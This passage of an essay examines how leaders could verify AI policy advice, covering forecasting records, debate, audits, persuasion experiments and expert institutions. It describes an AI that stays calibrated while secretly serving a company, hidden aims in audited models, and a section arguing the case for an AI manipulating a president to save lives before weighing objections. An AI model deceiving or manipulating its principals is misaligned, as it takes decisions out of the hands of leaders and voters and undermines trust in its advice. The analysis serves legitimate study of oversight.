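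ForecastBench, another comparison, gave a similar result. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters, though it noted that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also raised a problem that matters to any government. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had almost perfectly matched the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters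 on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they were given.

AI had therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by late 2026, without clearly surpassing them. The records also include little evidence about the conditional forecasts that policymakers need, such as how sanctions would change a rival's behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real country. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself,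 the subject on which the argument for waiting would most depend on their advice.

### How a good record can mislead

A leader can also be fooled by judging forecasters on the wrong score, such as calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

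Roughly, the ignorant forecaster looks for two neighbouring figures, such as 40 and 41 per cent, where the event has so far happened more often than forecast after the lower figure and less often than forecast after the higher one. The forecaster then picks between them at random, with the odds set so that errors don't build up whether or not the event happens next. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result by showing that a forecaster can pass an unlimited list of calibration tests at once if they know the list.

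The Brier score, which the American intelligence agencies used in their tournament, is more informative than calibration alone. Suppose an event happens on half the days. One advisor always gives it a 50 per cent chance. Another gives it 90 per cent on half the days and 10 per cent on the rest, and it happens at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.09. A leader should compare advisors on the same questions instead of checking whether one advisor is calibrated.

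Calibration also doesn't show whose interests an advisor serves. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed forecaster can pass a calibration test while choosing forecasts to influence the listener. Suppose floods come in 30 per cent of years, an AI knows in advance which years, and a minister pays for temporary barriers whenever the chance of a flood is at least 50 per cent. If the AI were honest, he would buy barriers in 30 per cent of years. If it secretly served the barrier company, it could say "50 per cent" in every flood year and in an equal number of dry years, and "zero" in the rest. Floods would follow half of its "50 per cent" forecasts, so it would be calibrated, but the minister would buy barriers in 60 per cent of years. He would notice only if he also had an advisor with a better Brier score.

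### Debate between AIs

In 2018 three OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two AIs, each trained to win, argue for different answers in front of a human judge. If one claimed that a reform would save £2 billion, the other could point to the page where the same saving was counted twice. The judge would then have to check only that page instead of the whole plan. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would generally be harder than exposing a lie. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle much harder questions by hearing two perfect debaters than by reading one advisor's proof.

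Goldman had reached a similar conclusion about human debates. A layperson who can't assess the arguments may still notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other cannot, which is some evidence of greater expertise. But he warned that a quick, smooth reply is poor evidence, because a well-coached witness can give one too. All modern chatbots reply quickly and smoothly, so their manner doesn't help a leader judge their advice.

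In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time without help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used weaker AIs as judges. These judges did better with debate than with a single advisor that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with the judges answering alone, debate helped most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed. A leader with a superhuman advisor would have a harder problem, because he could read every document and still not understand the argument.

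A dishonest debater could exploit this with a long argument containing a mistake that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which one AI breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that it works under certain assumptions, including that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Many political arguments may not meet that condition.

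In another 2025 study, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after consulting one AI. People who started out sceptical of mainstream views gained less, so debate may help least with a leader who already has a firm and mistaken opinion. Debate also needs a judge who wants the truth, which was missing from the kind of debate the South Korean politicians held when they quoted Gemini against each other.

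### When agreement is worth something

A leader could ask several AIs and act when they agree. Goldman showed that this can be worthless. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. More precisely, when adviser X believes a claim, the agreement of adviser Y is further evidence only if

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

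So Y must be at least somewhat able to avoid X's mistakes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. For example, a follower who chose his guru carefully gives some evidence that the guru is worth following. But AI systems trained on much the same text resemble each other, so this reply helps little with them.

Suppose two AIs each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is then right in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99 per cent. If shared training makes them both wrong on 8 per cent of questions, the figure falls to about 92 per cent, barely better than asking one AI.

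Existing AI systems agree a great deal. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models from different companies predict all 104 matches of the tournament. They chose the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, yet none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Much of this agreement may reflect obvious favourites. Still, a leader would learn much less from four AIs agreeing on a football match than from four independent experts agreeing. Consulting more AIs doesn't help on its own either, since Wilson found that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots did far worse than the best ten.

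Governments can measure how often two systems make the same mistakes on questions whose answers are now known, and choose advisors that make different mistakes. Some builders of forecasting bots already do this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes two teams that added the model Grok to their combinations because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. When advisors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so staff know where to look for errors.

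### Whose interests the advice serves

A leader should not count on noticing that an advisor is biased. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans to divide a city's remaining budget and then discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some versions of the chatbot to be liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety's by 6.6. People who recognised the bias seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, which is primitive by 2026 standards, and a better one would probably hide its bias more skilfully.

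Flattery is easier to detect, because a flattering AI gives different people different answers. A prime minister's staff could pose as supporters of a pension reform and ask the AI a hundred times what the reform will cost, then do the same as opponents. Repeating the question averages out random variation, so if the average estimate differs between the two groups, the AI is adjusting its estimate to suit the user. Egorov and Sonin show that varying both what users say they want and what they say they believe can reveal how strongly an AI's advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. But an AI that recognised the staff's test could pass it, and so could one that gave everyone the same answer slanted in its maker's favour.

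Outside auditors can look for hidden aims in the system itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A government that only buys access to a chatbot would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

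AI companies have begun to give more outsiders access. *AI #197*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, although OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. But the three successful teams knew that there was something to find, whereas an auditor who finds no hidden aim in a superhuman system can't be sure that it has none. The leader must also trust the auditors, so a government would probably want its own, but a foreign company might refuse to admit them.

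### Questions that nobody can check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that a well-meaning AI advisor that passes every test of loyalty could still lead people to wrong conclusions on philosophical questions, such as how much future generations matter or whether an AI can suffer. Nobody knows how to measure progress on these questions except by asking people whether an argument seems right. Dai thinks it may be easier for an AI to produce arguments that people accept than to make real progress. Training that rewards convincing answers could by itself cause an AI to mislead people without intending to.

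None of the other checks solves this problem. No future event will show whether the AI was right, so it cannot build a track record. Several systems might agree only because they learned from the same philosophers, and fallible humans would still judge a debate. An audit could show that the AI was sincere but not that it was right, since sincere philosophers have disagreed for centuries.

One reply is that leaders must decide such matters anyway, and that an AI as good as the best human philosophers would reason about them better than most presidents do. That may be true, but human philosophers influence governments slowly and rarely agree, whereas one popular AI could give the same wrong argument to every government in the same week. Dai would prefer a long pause in AI development while people work on these problems. If no pause is possible, he thinks good strategic advice from AI would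 help a great deal, provided people can tell how far to trust it.

### Deciding before the checks are finished

Leaders can rarely verify a whole recommendation in time, but they can often verify parts of it. Suppose an AI advises a government to close its airports because of a new virus. The advice depends on whether people without symptoms spread the virus, how many hospital beds are free, what the closure would cost and how much money the country should give up to save a life. Scientists could gather early evidence on symptomless spread within days or weeks, and officials could count the beds. Economists could at least check the cost estimate for obvious mistakes. How much to give up to save a life is a moral choice, and no check could show that the AI had it right.

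Advice on an arms treaty would be much harder to verify. It might depend on whether a rival would cheat on an agreement not yet signed, and the rival would have good reason to conceal its plans. The chance to negotiate might pass before the leader could find out whether the advice was right. The leader would have to judge the AI by the accuracy of its smaller predictions about the same government, by audits, and by whether differently trained systems agreed. These checks would not prove the advice right, but they would provide more evidence than presidents usually have when they trust a human adviser's opinion of a foreign leader.

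Because no check is perfect, a leader who dislikes the advice can always ask for another check. If cases of a virus double every four days, a two-week audit would let them grow about elevenfold (2 to the power 3.5). The leader would never have to say he had rejected the advice, and his caution might look responsible.

Leaders have demanded less evidence when they liked the conclusion. Truman ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a workable design, and the Bush administration relied on weapons estimates based on very little evidence. A leader's colleagues could try to distinguish honest doubt from an excuse by asking him, before he knows what the AI will recommend, which checks would satisfy him and how long they may take. If he then demands more checks only when the advice is unwelcome, they will have good reason to think that a lack of verification is not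 his real reason for rejecting it.

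## Whether AI should persuade reluctant leaders

A leader who keeps asking for more checks on advice he dislikes may never act on it. His AI advisor could accept this or try to change his mind. Experiments since 2024 suggest that AI is already good at persuading people, at least ordinary people in short written conversations.

### What the experiments found

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the chatbot answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues got similar results even when they told participants the chatbot was a human expert. But in 2026 a team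 led by Costello found that AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values moved opinions less than either. Giving it information about the participant added less than one point.

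Settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A more knowledgeable AI might therefore be just as persuasive without the errors.

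A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but the debaters did not improve significantly.

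The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the debaters' speed. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

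Most of these effects faded. When the researchers questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### From survey participants to presidents

None of these studies tried to persuade a political leader. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger, heard only one side and lost nothing by changing their minds. A president who changes his mind may have to break a promise and explain himself to his party. His staff can check all 37 claims after the conversation, and his rivals can use another AI to answer each one. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

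Changing a leader's opinion may not change policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated. A president who agreed in January to pay for vaccine factories would still have to hold that view until the budget passed in the autumn, while his finance minister and several lobbyists argued for other uses of the money.

In other ways a leader might be easier to persuade. An AI advisor could talk to him every day for years, learn far more about him than anyone could from a survey, and earn his trust by being right about other things. The effect of one conversation fades, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it.

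A leader would also know that the AI was trying to persuade him, and people tend to resent that. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue they cared about. On a seven-point scale, people rated contact that openly aimed to persuade about half a point less acceptable than contact that aimed to inform. They also found it more threatening to their freedom, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered acceptability by about another half point and made people think worse of the organisations behind the campaign.

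These participants only read a description of the contact, and a conversation may persuade people who would have objected to it beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they were talking to an AI.

### Argument, framing and manipulation

Suppose an AI must convince a president to spend $10 billion on preparing for a pandemic. It estimates that a severe pandemic has a 3 per cent chance of starting in any year. It also knows that the president's father died in an overcrowded hospital during an influenza epidemic, and that on the anniversary of his death the president is tired, upset and likely to agree to almost anything.

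An argument gives the president reasons he can examine. The AI could explain how it arrived at 3 per cent, how many people might die and what the money would buy, and let his staff check each point.

Framing means choosing between true descriptions of the same facts. A 3 per cent risk each year is also an 11 per cent risk over a four-year term (1 − 0.97⁴). The second figure sounds more alarming, but it may also be more useful to a leader who will serve the full term. The AI has to describe the risk somehow, so it can't avoid framing altogether, though it could give the leader both figures.

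Manipulation is harder to define. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines it as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Deception, by contrast, is an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if he understood what was happening. Falsely telling the president that the yearly risk was 20 per cent would be deception. Waiting until the night of the anniversary to bring up his father, because he would then sign anything, would be manipulation even if every word was true.

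Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative. Anthropic lets Claude appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. At an ordinary meeting, the AI could mention the father's death to help the president picture what a shortage of hospital beds does to families. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate. By this standard, the AI may try to make the president as worried as the risk warrants, but not panicked. The standard is less helpful for the conversation on the anniversary, because the AI could exploit the president's exhaustion even if it wanted him to feel only the right amount of worry.

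The method that worked best in the experiments may also bypass a leader's judgement while appearing to appeal to it. An AI that made 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour would seem to be arguing, but the president could not examine them at that speed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the president agrees for that reason, he has not judged the arguments themselves. Giving him the five best reasons and a day to have them checked would be fairer, though probably less persuasive.

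### The case for strong persuasion

The strongest reason for an AI to use whatever persuasion works is the number of lives at stake. If the president's refusal would lead to a million deaths, and one well-timed conversation about his father would change his mind, many people would want the AI to have that conversation. An AI that kept quiet would not be neutral, because it would know that its silence made those deaths more likely. Lobbyists who want the $10 billion for something else may also have no scruples about how they persuade him, and they can use AI too.

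An opponent can reply that instead of staying silent or manipulating the leader, the AI can argue its case every week and answer each of the lobbyists' claims. But argument will sometimes fail where manipulation would have succeeded, and then the number of lives at stake remains a serious reason to manipulate.

But a mistaken or misaligned AI could reason the same way. Anthropic warns that a series of plausible reasoning steps may convince Claude that an unusual action is justified. It wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to help over taking more drastic action on its own.

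### The case against

One objection is that manipulation violates the leader's autonomy, his right to reach conclusions by his own reasoning. This objection is weaker for a president than for a private citizen, such as a patient who refuses treatment and mostly puts himself at risk. A president who refuses to prepare for a pandemic puts millions of other people at risk, and his right to make up his own mind does not obviously outweigh their lives.

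Democratic authority is a better reason for restraint. Voters gave the president the power to choose between vaccine factories and a tax cut, and they can remove him if he chooses badly. If the AI could find an appeal that worked every time it disagreed with him, it would be making the decisions, and voters could not remove it. Defenders of this kind of persuasion could answer that voters want protection from epidemics, and that unelected civil servants and lobbyists influence presidents too. But they compete with one another and often fail. A single system that could persuade almost any leader would have much more power than any civil servant or lobbyist.

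People also cannot easily tell a good persuader from a bad one. Argument gives them some protection, because bad advice is usually harder to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI recommends 80 good policies and 20 bad ones to a president. If it only argues, he adopts 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad, because his staff catch many of the mistakes. If it manipulates him, he adopts 90 per cent of both.

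| Method | Good policies adopted | Bad policies adopted | Net benefit if a bad policy does as much harm as a good one does good | Net benefit if it does twice as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 48 | 4 | 44 | 40 |
| Manipulation | 72 | 18 | 54 | 36 |

Manipulation does better if a bad policy does as much harm as a good one does good, but worse if a bad policy does twice that much harm. If 99 of the 100 recommendations were good, manipulation would do better unless a bad policy did more than about 40 times that much harm. The case for manipulation is therefore strongest when the AI is almost always right.

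A president who could verify that the AI was that reliable would have good reason to accept its arguments, so it would have less need to manipulate him. If nobody could verify it, nobody would know that letting it manipulate him was safe. A president might also trust the AI completely but stand to lose power by following its advice. More arguments would do little to persuade him, because he already believes the advice. The AI would have to change what he wants, and the objection about democratic authority is strongest in that case.

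Manipulation could also destroy trust in the AI's later advice. If the president found out why the AI had chosen that evening, he might reject its next warning, however sound. A defender could reply that he may never find out, or that preventing one terrible pandemic would be worth the loss of trust.

A leader could stop trusting an AI without ever catching it manipulating him. If its developer openly allowed manipulation when the stakes were high enough, he would know that he could trust it least on the most important questions. If the developer kept this policy secret, one leak could discredit the AI with every government that used it. Anthropic similarly argues that Claude should be honest because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in it everywhere.

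### What Anthropic and OpenAI permit

Anthropic's rules would let Claude press a president quite hard. The company wants Claude to volunteer useful information, disagree with experts when it has good reason and tell people things they may not want to hear. It considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. Claude could tell the president, without being asked, that his country was not ready for a pandemic, but it could not exploit his psychological weaknesses or mislead him by emphasising only some of the facts.

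Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and, by default, to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. Claude could probably still warn a president that hospitals would run out of beds. Recommending that the president cancel a tax cut to pay for more beds would be closer to an unsolicited political opinion, unless the president had asked for it.

Claude has more freedom to help one person persuade another than to persuade people itself. Its honesty rules cover only what it sincerely asserts, so it can write a one-sided essay on request. If a health minister asked for the most persuasive possible memo to the president, Claude would decide whether to help mainly by weighing the harm the memo might do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model when it followed the researchers' instructions. The constitution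 covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company also has specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and a government might use one of those.

OpenAI has a similar document, the *Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, the company promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". An earlier version also prohibited steering users by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes it listed in its *Model Release Notes* concerned other subjects, such as how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises.

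Developers and users can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets, as OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. OpenAI's models also do not always follow the guidelines. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

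A government or lobbyist who disliked these rules could avoid both companies. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies.

### Consent, disclosure and publication

A president could agree in advance to let the AI press him. On taking office, he might instruct it to raise any neglected risk above a certain size every week until he acted or gave a written reason for refusing. He might also allow it to use emotional appeals that he would normally find intrusive. His consent would largely answer the objection about his autonomy, but the voters would not have agreed to the arrangement. Leaders who gave such permission would probably be more open to advice than most, and they could withdraw the permission as soon as the AI became annoying.

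Another possibility is to allow only methods that the AI would be willing to disclose. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. The AI could tell the president that it had mentioned his father because the statistics alone had not conveyed what a shortage of beds is like, but it could hardly tell him that it had waited until he was too tired to resist. The test applies only to the method, so the message itself may still anger a leader, as Peng Dehuai's letter infuriated Mao even though Peng had not manipulated him.

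Willingness to disclose is a weak safeguard by itself, because a badly trained AI might be willing to disclose anything. It would be safer to make the AI attach a note to each recommendation explaining what it emphasised, what it left out and why, so that the president's staff could check the note against the evidence. This would probably make the AI less persuasive, since older studies cited by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that warning people of an attempt to persuade them reduces its effect. Simply labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues.

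The AI could also publish its advice, so that the president, the opposition and the press all received the same text. Outside experts could then look for errors, and the AI could not privately tailor its appeal to the president. This might make it only slightly less persuasive, since tailoring messages to individuals added less than a point in the 2025 experiments. However, an advisor would know a president much better than those models knew the participants. A president who ignored published advice could lose votes, but that pressure would come from voters, who are entitled to remove him.

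Publishing the AI's advice has its own dangers. The AI would be trying to persuade millions of voters, who have no staff to check 37 claims, and a company or government that controlled the AI could use it for propaganda. Some advice, such as how to respond to a rival's military plans, has to stay secret. A president who expected every answer to become public might also stop asking questions. Advice on preparing for a pandemic is better suited to publication because most of it doesn't need to be secret. The AI could publish its 3 per cent estimate, the evidence for it and a list of what $10 billion would buy. The president could still refuse to spend the money, but the public would know he had been warned.

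## Institutions that make expert advice hard to ignore

Some governments have set up arrangements that make expert advice harder to refuse than a published warning. Some of these require leaders who reject the advice to explain why in public. Others put the advice into effect unless someone acts to stop it. A few let the experts make the decision themselves.

### Publish and explain

Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, usually about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, a body of independent experts, first publishes the limit it recommends. Ministers can choose a different limit, but they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament each year on the government's progress, and ministers must respond.

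The first six of these carbon budgets run from 2008 to 2037. Ministers set them at the levels the committee recommended, apart from differences in what the budgets counted. The fourth was the most contested. The Treasury and the business department opposed it in 2011, and the cabinet accepted it on condition of a later review, which left it unchanged.

British governments accepted the Climate Change Committee's advice on the first six carbon budgets, but a minister who accepts a limit for the 2030s will probably have left office before it applies. The policies needed to meet the limit are harder to accept. Britain met the first three budgets, helped by a recession and a pandemic, but in 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed for the country's 2030 target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans did not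 satisfy the Climate Change Act. Parliament can also repeal the Act, and the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 that her party would do so if it won power.

Fiscal councils use publicity in a similar way. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts what a budget will do to the public finances but does not recommend policies. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast, though the office had offered him one. Investors sold the pound and British government bonds, and Prime Minister Liz Truss resigned within weeks. The missing forecast was only part of the cause, because weaknesses in pension funds made the crisis worse. A 2024 law requires the office to assess any very large tax or spending measure, except in emergencies. In Hungary, by contrast, the government took away its fiscal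 council's funding and staff after the council questioned the budget in 2010.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on many new drugs, but it can overrule them. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the committees' votes from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's decisions. The agency disagreed with 22 per cent of the recommendations, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. It was less restrictive in the later case of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2020, none of the 11 committee members voted that the main trial was enough evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it the following year, and three members resigned.

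The FDA agreed with its committees in the other 78 per cent of cases, but this does not show how often they changed its mind, because the agency's own scientists read the same data and often reached the same conclusion. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If, to use invented numbers, the FDA approved 70 per cent of drugs and the committees recommended 75 per cent, they would agree 60 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) even if both ignored the evidence and each other.

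### Advice that takes effect unless someone stops it

In the 1980s the US military had many bases it no longer needed, but members of Congress protected the ones in their own districts. No major base closed between 1977 and 1988. Congress then agreed to a procedure that made closures much easier. Under the later version of this procedure, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures, an independent commission revised it, and the president accepted or rejected the list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

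An example with invented numbers shows why voting on the whole list mattered. Suppose 20 of the 435 districts in the House of Representatives each have an unneeded base. Closing a base costs its district $100 million but saves taxpayers $1 million in every district. If Congress votes on one base at a time, the member who would lose it fights hard and can easily win over colleagues who have only $1 million at stake. If Congress votes on the whole list, 415 districts gain $20 million each and only 20 districts lose $80 million each.

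All five base-closure lists issued between 1988 and 2005 took effect. The first four closed 97 major bases, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the fifth. Requiring opponents to act also helped. If three bodies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of acting on a proposal, it takes effect 12.5 per cent of the time when all three must approve it, and 87.5 per cent of the time when all three must act to stop it.

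The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes recommendations that decide part of England's health spending by default. It compares the cost of a treatment with the health that patients gain from it. Since 2002, the health service has had to pay for any treatment that a NICE appraisal recommends, normally within three months. A minister who wants to save money therefore cannot quietly leave a recommendation unimplemented, as some of the Cygnus recommendations were.

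The rule is much weaker when NICE rejects a drug. In 2010 David Cameron's government created the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016, when the government reformed it and gave NICE a larger role. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined 47 uses of drugs that the fund paid for and found that trials had shown longer survival for only 18 of them. Voters could see the patients who wanted these drugs, but few people could identify the patients who would have benefited if the money had been spent on other care.

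Ministers can also change the standard that experts apply. For years NICE generally accepted treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise both figures by £5,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States.

### Letting experts decide

Even a leader with perfect information may gain by giving up the power to make a decision. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in 1977, using an example about floods. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build levees there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build anyway and the government then builds the levees. A superhuman advisor that shared the government's aims would not prevent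 this, because once the houses were there, its correct advice would be to build the levees. To prevent it, the government needs a way to make its announcement binding.

Kydland and Prescott saw the same problem with inflation. Ministers can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. Employers and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without extra output.

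In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows the advantage and its limit. Society's loss is

inflation² + w × (output − 2)²

Inflation is in per cent, and output is the percentage by which production differs from its normal level. Society wants output to be 2 per cent above normal and gives this aim a weight, w, of 1. Output equals unexpected inflation plus a random shock, typically about 2 points, which policymakers see but the public cannot predict. A policymaker whose weight is w will produce average inflation of 2w per cent and offset a share w ÷ (1 + w) of each shock.

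| Who sets policy | Weight on output (w) | Average inflation | Share of shock offset | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 1 | 2% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Moderately conservative banker | 0.3 | 0.6% | 23% | 6.9 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0% | 0% | 8.0 |

Average output is normal in all three rows, so the government's extra inflation does not raise it. The banker who cares only about inflation does better than the government but ignores recessions. The moderate banker does best. The government in the first row already understands the economy perfectly, so better advice would not help it. An obedient AI in charge of interest rates would not help either, because everyone would know that ministers could order it to create inflation.

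The historical evidence broadly fits this theory. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation, while Italy, New Zealand and Spain averaged more than 7 per cent. Independence did not seem to reduce growth. But when Alex Cukierman and two colleagues (1992) included developing countries, they found that legal independence predicted low inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, how often governments replaced the head of the bank predicted inflation better.

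Countries averse to inflation may be more likely to choose independent central banks, so independence may not be what keeps their inflation low. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and the economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry, which dislikes inflation, produces both independence and low inflation. Sudden changes in independence are better evidence because a country's aversion to inflation is unlikely to change at the same moment. After the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, the future inflation implied by bond prices fell by about half a percentage point within weeks, though investors may partly have been reacting to what they inferred about a new government. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed a central bank governor in March 2021, two days after a large rise in interest rates. Inflation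 passed 85 per cent the following year, although higher energy prices contributed. Independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than comparing countries suggests.

### The American vaccine committee

A leader who cannot easily ignore expert advice can try to replace the experts. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose director makes the final decision. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that since 1964, all American vaccine policy had gone through the committee first. Federal law also requires most private health plans to cover the vaccines the committee recommends without charging patients.

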